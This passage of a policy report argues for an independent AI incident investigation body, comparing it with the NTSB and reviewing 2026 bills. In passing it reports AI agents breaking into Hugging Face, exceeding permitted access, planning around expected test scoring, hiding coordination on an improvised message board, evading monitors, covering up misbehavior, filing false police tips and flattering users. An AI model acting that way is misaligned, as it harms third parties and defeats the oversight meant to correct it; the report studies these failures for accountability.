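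The authority that would make an AI investigation body independent of developers would probably also let the president remove its leaders. The Supreme Court noted that some offices carry no executive power, citing *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 case that allowed a commission to investigate and inform the public even though Congress had chosen some of its members. An AI body that could only study and report might qualify as such an office, unless other courts adopt Friedrich's view, but it would have no more power over developers than the Cyber Safety Review Board had. If Congress let it issue subpoenas and sue to enforce them, it would be using the law against private companies, which the Court treats as executive power.

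The Congressional Research Service suggests that minimum attendance rules and supermajority votes, neither of which the Court has questioned, could still limit the damage. If a five-member board with at most three members from one party needed four votes to publish, at least one member of the other party would have to agree. But a president could dismiss or decline to appoint the other party's members, leaving the board unable to vote. Letting career staff publish the factual record without a vote would reduce this risk.

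Congress could also protect the chief investigator from dismissal, instead of the board. On November 10, 2026, a federal appeals court unanimously barred the administration from removing the director of Voice of America, the government-funded broadcaster, without the approval of an advisory board, as the law requires. The judges reasoned that the president still has control because he can remove the board's members, according to RedState's *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit in Voice of America* (2026). Trump had already dismissed six of the seven members, so the Senate would have to confirm replacements before the board could approve a removal. For an AI body, that delay might be long enough to finish an inquiry. But a willing board could approve the dismissal quickly, and the Supreme Court has not yet decided how far the president's removal power extends to such lower-ranking officials.

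The *Slaughter* majority had a point when it argued that agencies free of presidential control often become more subservient to Congress. The Chemical Safety Board, for example, survives because lawmakers fund it each year. No arrangement frees an investigation body from politics altogether, and dividing control between the president and Congress may be the most a statute can achieve.

### Parties with something to lose

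Even a board fully protected from presidential interference would need help from the companies it investigated. On July 17, 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people aboard. The NTSB concluded in 2000 that fuel vapor in the center tank had ignited, most likely because of a short circuit outside the tank. Boeing was a party to the investigation. In 1980 it had studied overheating in the center tanks of the Air Force's version of the 747, but the board did not receive the study until 1999, after investigating the heating of the tank for nearly three years. Boeing may have withheld the study deliberately, or its civil and military staff may have failed to share information.

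The party system offers little protection against such an omission, because investigators cannot request a study they do not know exists. Rival parties might have spotted a false claim about the fuel tanks, but they were unlikely to know about a report Boeing had written for the Air Force.

In the NTSB's party system, companies involved in an accident help investigate it. RAND, a research institute, reviewed the system for the NTSB in a study published around the end of 1999. The study found an inherent conflict of interest, since the companies most likely to help with an investigation are also the most likely to be sued over the accident. It advised the NTSB to draw more on independent specialists at universities, NASA and government laboratories, but did not recommend abolishing the system, because the board could not replace the companies' knowledge.

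RAND's advice suits AI, where the conflict is probably worse because there may be no rival party to challenge the developer. When an agent submits a false police tip, for example, the developer may be the only party that understands the system. Hugging Face was an exception because it had its own records and engineers, and good reason to challenge OpenAI's account.

Rival developers would bring expertise to an investigation. Members of Miller's trade group disagreed about a similar idea for the cyber board. Some valued the industry's wide view of threats, while others feared that competitors would influence the findings. In AI, rivals might also agree with one another too readily. If every leading developer rewards agents for finishing tasks almost regardless of the consequences, none has much interest in a finding that the practice is unsafe.

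Independent specialists also have conflicts of interest. METR's researchers have acknowledged that it relies on developers' goodwill for access, and academics may depend on developers for grants or computing credits. An investigation body could remove much of this dependence by paying the specialists itself and guaranteeing them access by law. It could still use the developer's engineers to explain the records, as long as its own staff could test their explanations.

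The TWA 800 study also suggests that a developer that joins an investigation should have to search its earlier tests and internal research for similar behavior, and that a senior executive should certify the result under oath. Dishonest executives might still omit something, but an honest company with separate teams would have to ask the team that knew about the behavior.

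## Where the comparison with aviation fails and where it holds

Even a well-protected investigation body would operate in an industry very different from aviation. Most of the difficulties this creates came up before today's AI systems existed, in the debate over whether computer security needed its own NTSB.

### The argument over an NTSB for cybersecurity

In 1991 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, proposed a repository of computer security failures and mentioned the NTSB. Researchers repeated the idea over the next three decades with little result. In 2018, after a congressman asked about creating a "Computer Network Safety Board", Rosenzweig set out objections to the idea in *The NTSB as a Model for Cybersecurity*. He cited more than 53,000 security incidents in one year, far more than the number of serious transport accidents, and expected that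 investigators would sometimes be unable to identify a cause. He also argued that attackers adapt, so publishing a recommended improvement would "set a new target for malicious actors", and that companies would need stronger protection from lawsuits than airlines have. He considered none of these objections fatal, provided that the board aimed to reduce risk and did not promise to eliminate it.

In *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (2021), Knake, Shostack and Wheeler reported on a Harvard Belfer Center workshop of more than 70 experts. They noted that aviation differs from cybersecurity because it puts lives at stake, is heavily regulated and seldom faces an adversary. They still favored a board to investigate cyber incidents, and thought it would need subpoena power.

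The Cyber Safety Review Board has since answered some of these objections in practice. It dealt with the volume of incidents by choosing only three subjects in about three years. It never learned how hackers obtained Microsoft's signing key, but it still established that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. It published its findings even though hackers could read them. The board could not show how to handle a company that refuses to answer questions, because it had no power to compel answers.

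### Harm without a crash site

A plane crash happens in one place at one time, and nobody disputes that it happened. Most computer intrusions have no equivalent of a crash site, so a board first has to discover them, as Knake and colleagues point out. Harm from AI can be even harder to see, because it may consist of slightly worse answers given to many people, none of whom has reason to suspect a pattern.

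Suppose an update to a chatbot raises the share of conversations containing dangerous medical advice from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. At ten million conversations a day, that is a rise from 100 dangerous conversations to 300. A doctor whose patients have had a thousand conversations with the chatbot would probably see none of them. An investigator who compared 100,000 conversations from before the update with 100,000 from after it would expect one dangerous conversation in the first sample and three in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. With a million conversations in each sample, the expected numbers are 10 and 30, and chance would very rarely produce so wide a gap. Only someone who can search millions of conversations could detect the increase, and that is usually the developer.

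Finding it takes methods closer to epidemiology than to crash investigation. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish reconstructing a single event from analyzing many events together, which aviation researchers also do to find common types of incident and predict new ones. The NTSB has done both. In the early 1990s it studied why improvements in aviation safety were leveling off. Paul Heaton, an economist who proposed a similar agency for police violence, argued in The Regulatory Review's *How Transportation Safety Review Can Play a Role in Regulating Law Enforcement* that investigators can see some causes only when they combine incidents that each look unique.

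To investigate harm spread thinly across many people, the body would also need statisticians, access to large samples of conversations under strict privacy rules, and an agreed definition of what to count. The party system would have to change too, because a faulty chatbot could affect millions of people. Knake and colleagues thought that even the SolarWinds hack, which breached roughly nine federal agencies and a hundred companies, might have involved too many parties.

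The body would also have to leave most incidents uninvestigated. Knake and colleagues estimated that a threshold of $20 million in losses would produce about ten cybersecurity investigations a year. Serious agent incidents are still few enough to manage, with 44 documented by METR by July 2026. But a financial threshold would exclude the agents that used a German wiki as a message board, which caused almost no financial loss. Knake and colleagues saw the same problem in an attack on Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, which compromised the records of 40,000 patients. They suggested that such a case could deserve a board's attention whatever the financial loss.

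### Models that change faster than reports

The NTSB takes 20 months on average to publish the reports its board approves, while developers replace their leading models within months. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a similar problem for audits before release, which have "a moving target". Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July 2026. By October, such attacks had almost disappeared in simulations with its successor, Mythos 5.1. A report the following summer on how to correct Mythos 5 would have been mainly of historical interest.

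But the cause of an incident can outlast the model. Claude Opus 4.6's break-in of January 2026 and Mythos 5's attack six months later both involved faulty reasoning about whether the target was part of the exercise. A developer carries training methods, test environments and management habits from one model to the next, so even a slow report on the January break-in could have helped. Knake and colleagues noticed similarly that in computer security, attackers change their addresses and tools quickly, but the broad types of attack change slowly.

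The remedy is to publish in stages. Knake and colleagues distinguish quick work to identify what is happening, slower work on what went wrong, and the slowest work on which safeguards failed and how products should change. International aviation rules already require a preliminary report within 30 days. Wijk and colleagues published their report on the Hugging Face breach 44 days after the attack ended, without legal powers and after negotiating redactions. A body with a right to the records could probably publish a factual account within a month and its analysis within six months, and recommend urgent changes in between. The developer would also need to preserve the old model.

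### Attackers who read the report

An AI incident report could help somebody cause the next incident, which is seldom a concern for aviation investigators. The aviation rule that gives the FBI the lead when a crash looks intentional would also take some of the most important cases away from an AI body, such as a criminal using an AI agent to hack a hospital. The rule fits poorly when no person appears to have intended the attack, as with the one on Hugging Face.

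A safety board can investigate a hostile act. After a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, the Dutch Safety Board identified the type of weapon, and prosecutors separately looked for the people responsible. Leaving such work entirely to prosecutors has drawbacks because, as Knake and colleagues observe, an indictment may take years and is meant to convict someone, not to teach defenders. Companies can take even longer to disclose what happened. In 2011, hackers stole secrets from RSA that protected its widely used login devices. Important facts, including missed chances to stop the theft, came out only a decade later, when nondisclosure agreements expired.

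Rosenzweig's worry that publication helps attackers applies most to unfixed flaws and less to the general cause of an incident. Many attackers keep using published flaws that already have a fix, and an intruder will quickly discover that a company has no barriers inside its network. Silence also helps attackers, because they can reuse the same method on other victims.

AI agents can themselves read published incident reports, a possibility the cybersecurity debate did not cover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had read a paper describing the exercises they were taking, and they built their plans around the scoring they expected. A detailed account of how agents avoided a monitor could reach later agents through their training data or a web search, which is a good reason to withhold the method. The body could still publish that the monitor failed, how often it failed, and what the developer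 should do about it.

### Competitors and each other's safety

Airlines gain from one another's safety, since a crash can frighten passengers away from all of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that people have long regarded safety as necessary to the air travel business. An AI developer has a weaker incentive of this kind because its agents may harm people who aren't its customers, such as the Philadelphia police. A developer that slows down to investigate may also fall behind its rivals.

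But safety has not always come before competition in aviation either. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from a more efficient Airbus jet, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that management often overruled technical experts who raised concerns and put the manufacturer's timeline first. And AI developers have some interest in each other's conduct. OpenAI's breach prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and a disaster at one company could bring restrictions on all of them.

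Still, a body that relied on voluntary cooperation would probably do badly. Knake and colleagues expected few companies to cooperate fully unless they had to. Aviation companies usually cooperate with the NTSB, which can subpoena those that don't. An AI body would probably need subpoenas more often. Knake and colleagues also warned that legal protection alone does not encourage disclosure and may make companies more secretive. Congress could instead protect a developer's report from use in lawsuits only if the developer had reported the incident on time and handed over the evidence.

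### Recommendations without a regulator

The FAA can turn an NTSB recommendation into a binding rule, but it has not done so for the collision-warning equipment the board has recommended since 2008. The United States has no comparable agency for AI. Its center for testing AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, cannot write binding rules. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a center with $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader. The center has stopped publishing its research, and officials have asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

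The government can act quickly when it wants to. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that it imposed export controls in June that forced Anthropic to remove public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lawmakers from both parties questioned the legal basis, a company sued, and the Commerce Department withdrew the controls at the end of the month. Export controls can take a model off the market, but they are a poor way to make a developer keep its logs or repair a test environment.

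The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models, but the public may learn little from the investigations that the EU AI Act requires. Providers must investigate serious incidents, yet *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that providers of AI systems have no specific duty to report their findings.

Without a regulator, there is also no outside body to weigh the cost of a recommendation. Rosenzweig notes that some NTSB recommendations are too expensive to justify, because the board's job does not include comparing costs with benefits. In transport, the regulator makes that comparison afterward. An AI developer would make it alone, knowing that it would have to pay for the change.

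This difference weakens an AI body more than any other, but it affects only what happens after the body reaches its findings. Publicity would help a little. Before the House revised its ALERT Act, the NTSB published a side-by-side comparison showing where the bill fell short of the board's recommendations (WTOP News, *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths*, 2026). Congress could also require developers to respond publicly to recommendations within 90 days, as the Secretary of Transportation must, and federal agencies could refuse to buy from a developer that had not acted on a serious recommendation.

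There is also a case for creating the investigators before the regulator. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicize them. An investigation body created first could give Congress evidence for any rules it writes, and could later examine whether the new regulator was doing its job.

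### No Annex 13

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets out in advance who investigates when an airliner crashes abroad. The country where the accident happened normally leads. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed or built, or where its operator is based, may each appoint a representative, who can bring technical advisers.

Investigations under ICAO Annex 13 have the sole purpose of preventing future accidents. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a chart by the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, gives the timetable. The lead country issues a preliminary factual report within 30 days and sends its draft final report to the other countries for comment. It publishes the final report within 12 months or, if it needs longer, an interim statement on each anniversary. Countries with a special interest, such as those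 whose citizens died, may send experts, who may visit the scene and receive the factual information released, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*.

No such agreement covers AI. Under rules like Annex 13, Australia would have led the investigation of the OpenAI agent that read non-public files on an Australian government portal, an American representative would have taken part, and OpenAI's engineers could have attended as advisers. Even then, governments would have to agree on where an AI incident happens. An agent may run on servers in one country, pass through a platform in another and cause harm in a third, and each government could claim the lead.

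Countries began investigating air crashes without a treaty. In the United States, a 1926 law made the government responsible for these investigations, 25 years before Annex 13 existed. An American AI body could also start without one, and it would be unusually well placed because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American. Investigators in other countries could examine the damage but would have to ask for the transcripts. An American body would have the same difficulty if a Chinese developer's model caused harm in the United States.

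Some of the trust that Annex 13 depends on could come from national law. Under the U.S. Code, the NTSB must withhold its records on a foreign accident until the country leading the investigation publishes its final report or allows their release, or until two years have passed since the accident. Foreign investigators can therefore share evidence with the NTSB without the agency making it public right away. A law creating an AI body could include the same protection.

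### Accidents that nobody can afford

Aviation became safe partly because people studied its crashes. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares today's AI with the airplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and scientific progress to make safe. The article adds that, for anyone who fears humanity could lose control of AI, AI is the first technology where "we can't afford to learn that way." An investigation body cannot be the main defense against an accident that leaves nobody able to act on its report.

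NASA runs a confidential system that receives roughly 100,000 reports of aviation near misses a year. Individuals file the reports, not companies, and the form does not ask about their employer. Staff quickly remove identifying details so that a subpoena cannot reach them. Knake and colleagues expect that companies, too, would talk more freely about near misses, because a safeguard worked and a lawsuit is less likely. Sources would be hard to keep anonymous in an AI version, because so few companies build leading models that a description of an incident might identify the company and even the team.

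A minor event can also reveal a major one if somebody pursues it. The security company FireEye uncovered the SolarWinds campaign by investigating a seemingly minor problem with a login check. More than 100 employees worked on the case for weeks. Palo Alto Networks had stopped an intrusion by the same hackers and traced it to its SolarWinds server, but did not look further. Knake and colleagues think a deeper investigation might have exposed the campaign sooner. OpenAI's agents had been setting up improvised message boards for at least two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so at least one serious AI incident had smaller forerunners. Nobody knows whether a loss of control would have them too.

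### Where AI is easier to investigate

Investigators can run a copy of an AI system from the moment before it went wrong, as AISI did with Mythos 5, whereas they cannot repeatedly crash the same airplane. They could also test a recommendation before issuing it by running the system with and without the proposed change.

Replays also help with a problem that the cybersecurity workshop could not solve. If investigators conclude that a certain barrier would have stopped an intruder, someone can always object that the intruder would have found another way in. Some participants feared that such questions would turn a factual inquiry into speculation. Investigators cannot rerun a human intruder, but they can rerun an AI agent with the barrier added and see what it does. Their answer would hold only for the conditions they managed to reproduce.

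An AI system can record everything it reads, writes and does, whereas an aircraft's two recorders capture only cockpit sounds and a set of measurements. But companies do not always keep full records. METR also warned in October 2026 that AI systems are beginning to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as critical security systems. Investigators would have to check an AI system's records more skeptically than an aircraft's.

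The largest advantage comes after the investigation, when a developer that runs its model on its own servers can correct it for every user at once, while mechanics may have to repair a fleet of aircraft one by one. But a bad change spreads just as fast. In April 2025, an OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users reached a huge number of people in the days before the company withdrew it. A developer also cannot correct copies of an open model that people have downloaded, such as the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to study the attack. For those copies, an investigation body could only publish a warning and recommend that users install a newer version.

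### Secret uses and reports in two parts

Some AI incidents will happen out of public view. Lau and colleagues describe a June 2026 presidential memorandum that directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, along with an order for a classified process to assess leading models. In August, the White House said it would not publish the details of its framework for vetting these models.

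Aviation has the same gap. Federal law leaves accidents that involve only military aircraft outside the NTSB's normal duties, and the armed forces investigate them. The comparison holds here, but it is not reassuring, because the Army withheld its own inquiry for five months after the Washington collision. An AI body could at least keep jurisdiction whenever a secret system harms civilians, and employ a few investigators with security clearances.

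Secrecy within an ordinary investigation is easier to handle. Knake and colleagues suggest public reports with classified appendices, and the NTSB's rules on cockpit recordings offer a model for separating what is published from what is withheld. Under the U.S. Code, the board's records are public unless an exception applies. The board may never release a cockpit recording itself, but it must publish every part of the transcript that it considers relevant, at its public hearing or when most of the factual reports enter the docket. It may also refer to a recording in its recommendations. Spokane Public Radio's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) traces the restriction to a 1988 crash in Texas, where the tape had captured the crew joking about flight attendants' dating habits before the accident, though the law's own notes date the first version to 1982, six years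 before the crash, and a restatement to 1990.

An AI body could divide its reports in a similar way.

| Material | Public part | Restricted part |
|---|---|---|
| Course of the incident | Timeline, harm done, safeguards that failed | Exact commands, and flaws that nobody has fixed |
| Agent's written reasoning | Every passage the body considers relevant | The full transcripts |
| Evasion of monitoring | That it happened, how often, and whether anyone noticed | The method |
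| People affected | How many, and in what way | Names and conversations |
| Training | The practice that contributed, in general terms | Data, detailed methods and weights |
| Secret government use | The failure and the recommendations | The mission, location and capabilities |

The body, not the developer, would decide what is relevant, whereas OpenAI limited how much of its agents' reasoning the outside investigators could quote. The body should give a reason for each omission and a date for reconsidering it, since the details of a flaw no longer need to be secret once everyone has fixed it. The restricted part would go to the companies exposed to the same flaw, the regulators and a committee of Congress. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* warns that if only a few people can see the details, those people must be held to account, and suggests partial publication or regular reports on trends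 to oversight bodies.

In May 2026 the NTSB discovered that material it had published could reveal a restricted cockpit recording. The recording came from a UPS cargo plane that had crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, the previous November, killing 15 people. To show its analysis of an unexplained ringing on the recording, the board had published spectrograms, which are images of a sound's frequencies. Members of the public used them to recreate the pilots' voices, and one man with no knowledge of audio told NPR that it took him about ten minutes with AI coding tools. *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit* (Skores, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who told CNN, "Nobody was aware that you can recreate audio from a picture." The board closed its entire public docket system while it checked for similar material, and 41 dockets were still under review at the end of the month.

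Readers would be more likely to reconstruct withheld information from an AI body's reports than from the NTSB's, because they would include skilled attackers with capable models. A paraphrased transcript might reveal a withheld exploit, and a timeline might identify an unnamed victim. Before publishing, the body could give the public part to several strong AI models and ask them to reconstruct what was withheld. If one succeeded, the editors could change the passage that revealed it.

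## The proposals compared

Congress has not assigned any agency to investigate AI incidents and publish the results, although the idea is ten years old. In 2016 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, called for a National Algorithms Safety Board in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He wanted independent experts to review important algorithms before anyone used them, inspect them in operation, and, like the NTSB, investigate disasters.

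In 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, could find only two organizations that were actively collecting AI incidents, and both relied on reports from the public. CSET also found that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare, while investigation boards in transportation had identified root causes that led to safety measures. It therefore recommended mandatory reporting of certain incidents, voluntary reporting of the rest, and an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. Most of the proposals made in 2026 would either create investigators without requiring incident reports or require reports without requiring anyone to investigate them.

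### Two boards for cyber incidents

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. It follows the NTSB more closely than any other current bill. According to ExecutiveGov, the five-member board could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings and recommendations, but it could not regulate. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that the president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them. The article presents the bill as a response to AI models that escape test environments and reach live systems.

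The board would investigate major cybersecurity incidents in civilian federal systems and other systems, especially those that support critical infrastructure. It would also run a voluntary, anonymized channel for near misses and examine failures of regulatory oversight, so it could criticize government agencies as the NTSB criticized the FAA. One possible subject is the Department of Agriculture. ExecutiveGov cites an inspector general's review, which found that 73 of the department's 82 known AI uses had no authorization to operate and did not appear in its cybersecurity tracking system. If one of those systems caused an incident, investigators would struggle to establish what it had permission to do.

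Neither account of Markey's bill says whether investigators could subpoena model weights or federal agencies, or run a model themselves. The 2023 bill for the Cyber Safety Review Board exempted federal agencies from subpoenas, so it is worth specifying in Markey's bill whether they are covered.

On November 18, 2026, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would place a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The board would open reviews by majority vote. It could not regulate, enforce rules or assign civil or criminal liability. The bill includes rules on conflicts of interest and access to information, but the article does not mention subpoenas. ExecutiveGov's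 *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that the board would choose cases using published criteria.

This proposal would recreate the Cyber Safety Review Board, this time through an act of Congress. That would be an improvement, because the Department of Homeland Security effectively closed the old board in January 2025, and a new secretary could not lawfully close one that Congress had created. But CISA advises companies and agencies on their defenses, and it helped write the October 2026 federal guidance on AI incidents. When those defenses fail, its advice may be one of the causes, and the investigators would work in the same agency as the people who gave it.

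### A risk board that would not investigate

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, drafted the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in July 2026. It would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST, the federal standards institute. The board would work out how to test whether a model's abilities pose a serious risk and write best practices on matters such as cybersecurity and insider threats. Despite the board's similar name, the bill gives it no duty to investigate incidents.

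The heads of NIST, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Commerce Department and the Treasury would each choose at least one member. The Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, including some who work for AI developers. Members could not take part in decisions that would directly and materially benefit them or their employers. They would need a top-secret clearance and would lose their seats if they were refused one.

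The bill would also have NIST run a public database of AI incidents. Companies, researchers and civil society groups could submit cases, and NIST would identify "causal factors" in the AI system, its deployment or its operation. An event would count as a safety incident if it materially increased the risk to life, health, property or the environment, even if nobody was harmed, so the definition is wider than California's. NIST would have to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident. But submission would be voluntary, and the database provisions give NIST no power to demand evidence, so it would often identify the cause that the submitter had suggested.

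The bill's most useful provision for an investigator would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. If the NSA kept a hash of the weights, investigators could later confirm that the model a developer gave them was the one it had released. The bill does not provide for keeping a hash, and a hash would not have helped after the Hugging Face breach, because most of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased prototype.

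### A think tank's brief and a guide for Utah

A September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara of the think tank GovAI comes closest to CSET's whole package. It recommends that the law require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It would extend reporting to incidents during training, testing and internal use, where most of the cases that developers disclosed in 2026 took place. Kara also wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve, try out safe harbors for companies that report early and candidly, and make it easier to trace an agent to its operator. Better tracing might have helped OpenAI discover sooner that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

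Kara also recommends that developers write plans to fix their failures and that someone check whether they carried them out. That would partly make up for the lack of a regulator to act on recommendations. However, GovAI's summary of the brief does not define "sufficiently serious" or name an investigator, so a law that let developers hire their own investigators could satisfy its wording.

The Aspen Policy Academy, a nonpartisan training program, has written a guide for starting on a smaller scale, by investigating incidents in Utah's regulatory sandbox. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the sandbox, which exempts companies from certain rules while officials watch how their products perform. According to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*, officials, developers and industry experts would look for the root cause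 together when a generative AI system caused direct harm. Companies in the sandbox would sign a pledge to publish the findings.

The state has some leverage over these companies, because they want the exemptions. But the office that granted an exemption would also organize the inquiry into what followed, and a definition based on direct harm leaves out near misses. Michelle Sipics, who wrote the guide, expects the practice to spread mainly by example, and told StateScoop that consistent federal oversight is still "a ways off".

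### Exchanges, reports and audits

Other proposals would not create an investigation body. On August 4, 2026, more than 120 technology organizations in the NVIDIA-backed Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation, which hosts the alliance, argued that companies usually investigate AI security incidents internally and that the lessons stay inside the company, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Under the draft principles, companies would report incidents and near misses confidentially, promptly notify anyone affected and analyze the cases together. The exchange could then publish tests, detection rules and guidance.

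Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who doubted that six embedded evaluators could audit a leading developer, supports SAFE. He points out that when an agent uses access it should not have had, there is no patch to issue or flaw to list in the usual databases. He expects near misses to be the most valuable material, because nobody publishes an agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary. This is a good argument for an exchange, but OpenAI could have joined one without disclosing its agents' use of the German wiki. SAFE's rules would apply equally to open and proprietary systems, and no single vendor could control its findings. Still, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* presents open models as the foundation of secure AI, so companies that sell closed models may not regard the alliance as neutral.

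The White House is already setting up a reporting process that needs no legislation. According to Hoefer, its new task force told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately, and the White House then asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, to design the procedure. Hoefer expects the accumulating reports to show which control failures recur and which safeguards catch them. That seems right, but the reports would go to officials, and his account mentions no independent inquiry or duty to publish. Michael also works for a department that uses AI itself.

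The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), proposed by Representative Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would require developers to notify the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a model has tried to deceive its operators, evade oversight, gain unauthorized access or copy its own weights out of a test environment. Developers would also have to report certain dangerous abilities and near misses. A near miss is a case where only luck or someone else's actions prevented serious harm, not one where the developer's own safeguards did.

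Under Moran's bill, developers could report candidly because nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it. No government could use one to regulate or punish that company either, except for breaking the reporting rule itself. Plaintiffs and prosecutors could still build a case from other evidence. The tradeoff is that the public would not see the reports, because they would be exempt from public records laws. The Secretary would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days about any supplemental report a developer files as it learns more.

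The bill also lets the Secretary subpoena witnesses and records and impose fines of up to $2 million for each day a violation continues. These powers exist to enforce the duty to report. If a developer reported on time and gave an honest but mistaken explanation, the Commerce Department would have no clear authority to investigate the actual cause.

The FRONTIER Act relies on private auditors. It would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with four cosponsors. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, identifies it as the oversight core of *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June. According to Cybersecurity Dive,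 that draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" certified by a federal testing center.

Such an auditor would check whether a company met the law's transparency requirements. Unlike an investigation body, it would not have to wait for an incident, and it might find weak monitoring before an agent exploited it. But if the company followed a flawed published framework, the auditor might find nothing wrong, like the auditors of the chartered jet whose landing tables assumed a dry runway. The developer would also choose its own auditor.

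### Side by side

In this table, "unstated" means that the proposal, or the published accounts of it, do not settle the point.

| Proposal | What starts an inquiry | Power to compel evidence | Access to models | Who appoints | What the public sees | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's board | A major cyber incident, especially in federal systems or critical infrastructure; also near misses | Subpoena | Unstated | The president, with Senate confirmation | Findings and recommendations | Senate bill, introduced in September |
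| ROOT CAUSE board, in CISA | A majority vote on a major cyber incident | Rules on access to information; subpoena unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Selection criteria; publication of reports unstated | House bill, introduced November 18 |
| Warner's risk board, in NIST | Nothing; NIST reviews incidents that others submit | None over incidents | NSA access before release, including weights | Five agency heads; the Commerce Secretary adds outsiders | An anonymized database | Senate draft from July |
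| GovAI's brief | A "sufficiently serious" incident or near miss | Developers must preserve specified data; who can demand it unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Lessons for the industry; a public report unstated | Recommendation |
| Aspen guide for Utah | Direct harm from a generative AI system | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Findings, under a company pledge | Recommendation |
| SAFE | A company's confidential report | None | Unstated | Unstated; no vendor may control findings | Tests, rules and guidance | Draft principles |
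| White House process | A developer's disclosure | Unstated | Unstated | The task force | Unstated | In design since October |
| Moran's bill | A developer's report; the government checks only compliance | Subpoena, to enforce reporting | Unstated | No new body; reports go to the Commerce Secretary | Nothing by default | House text from June |
| FRONTIER Act | No incident needed | Developers must submit to audits | Unstated | A federal center certifies auditors; developers retain them | Developers' risk frameworks and reports | House bill, introduced July 23 |

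Investigators may be unable to test a developer's explanation of an incident without running the model. Only Warner's bill provides for access to models, and it gives that access to an intelligence agency for a purpose other than investigating incidents.

Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to start again. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers plan to investigate after that date. On December 3 the House Homeland Security Committee announced a hearing on AI threats and major IT failures, but its list of announcements shows no vote on the ROOT CAUSE Act.

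Democrats will control both chambers, which probably helps Markey. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Markey joked on election night that Congress would need to plant new forests for all the subpoenas it would be printing. It also reports that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. A board whose work crossed cybersecurity, commerce and consumer protection could meet the same resistance. President Trump would have to sign Markey's bill, or Congress would have to override his veto, before he could nominate the board's members.

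### How they would have applied in 2026

Both proposed boards are cybersecurity boards, so they could investigate AI mainly when it hacks something. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify for either, provided that "major" covers a break-in with little financial damage. Markey's board could treat Mythos 5's attack on a real software project as a near miss. Neither board would have clear authority over the visa applications and false murder tip that Anthropic's models filed, because the models used forms open to anyone and did not break into anything. The GPT-4o update that flattered users would be further outside the boards' scope, as would a chatbot that gave slightly worse medical advice to millions of people.

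Moran's bill might have produced the earliest warning of the Hugging Face attack. After a package server at OpenAI crashed on July 4, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. That fits the bill's wording on unauthorized access to "tools, systems, or privileges". If responders discovered the takeover that same day, the bill's seven-day deadline would have fallen on July 11, the day agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

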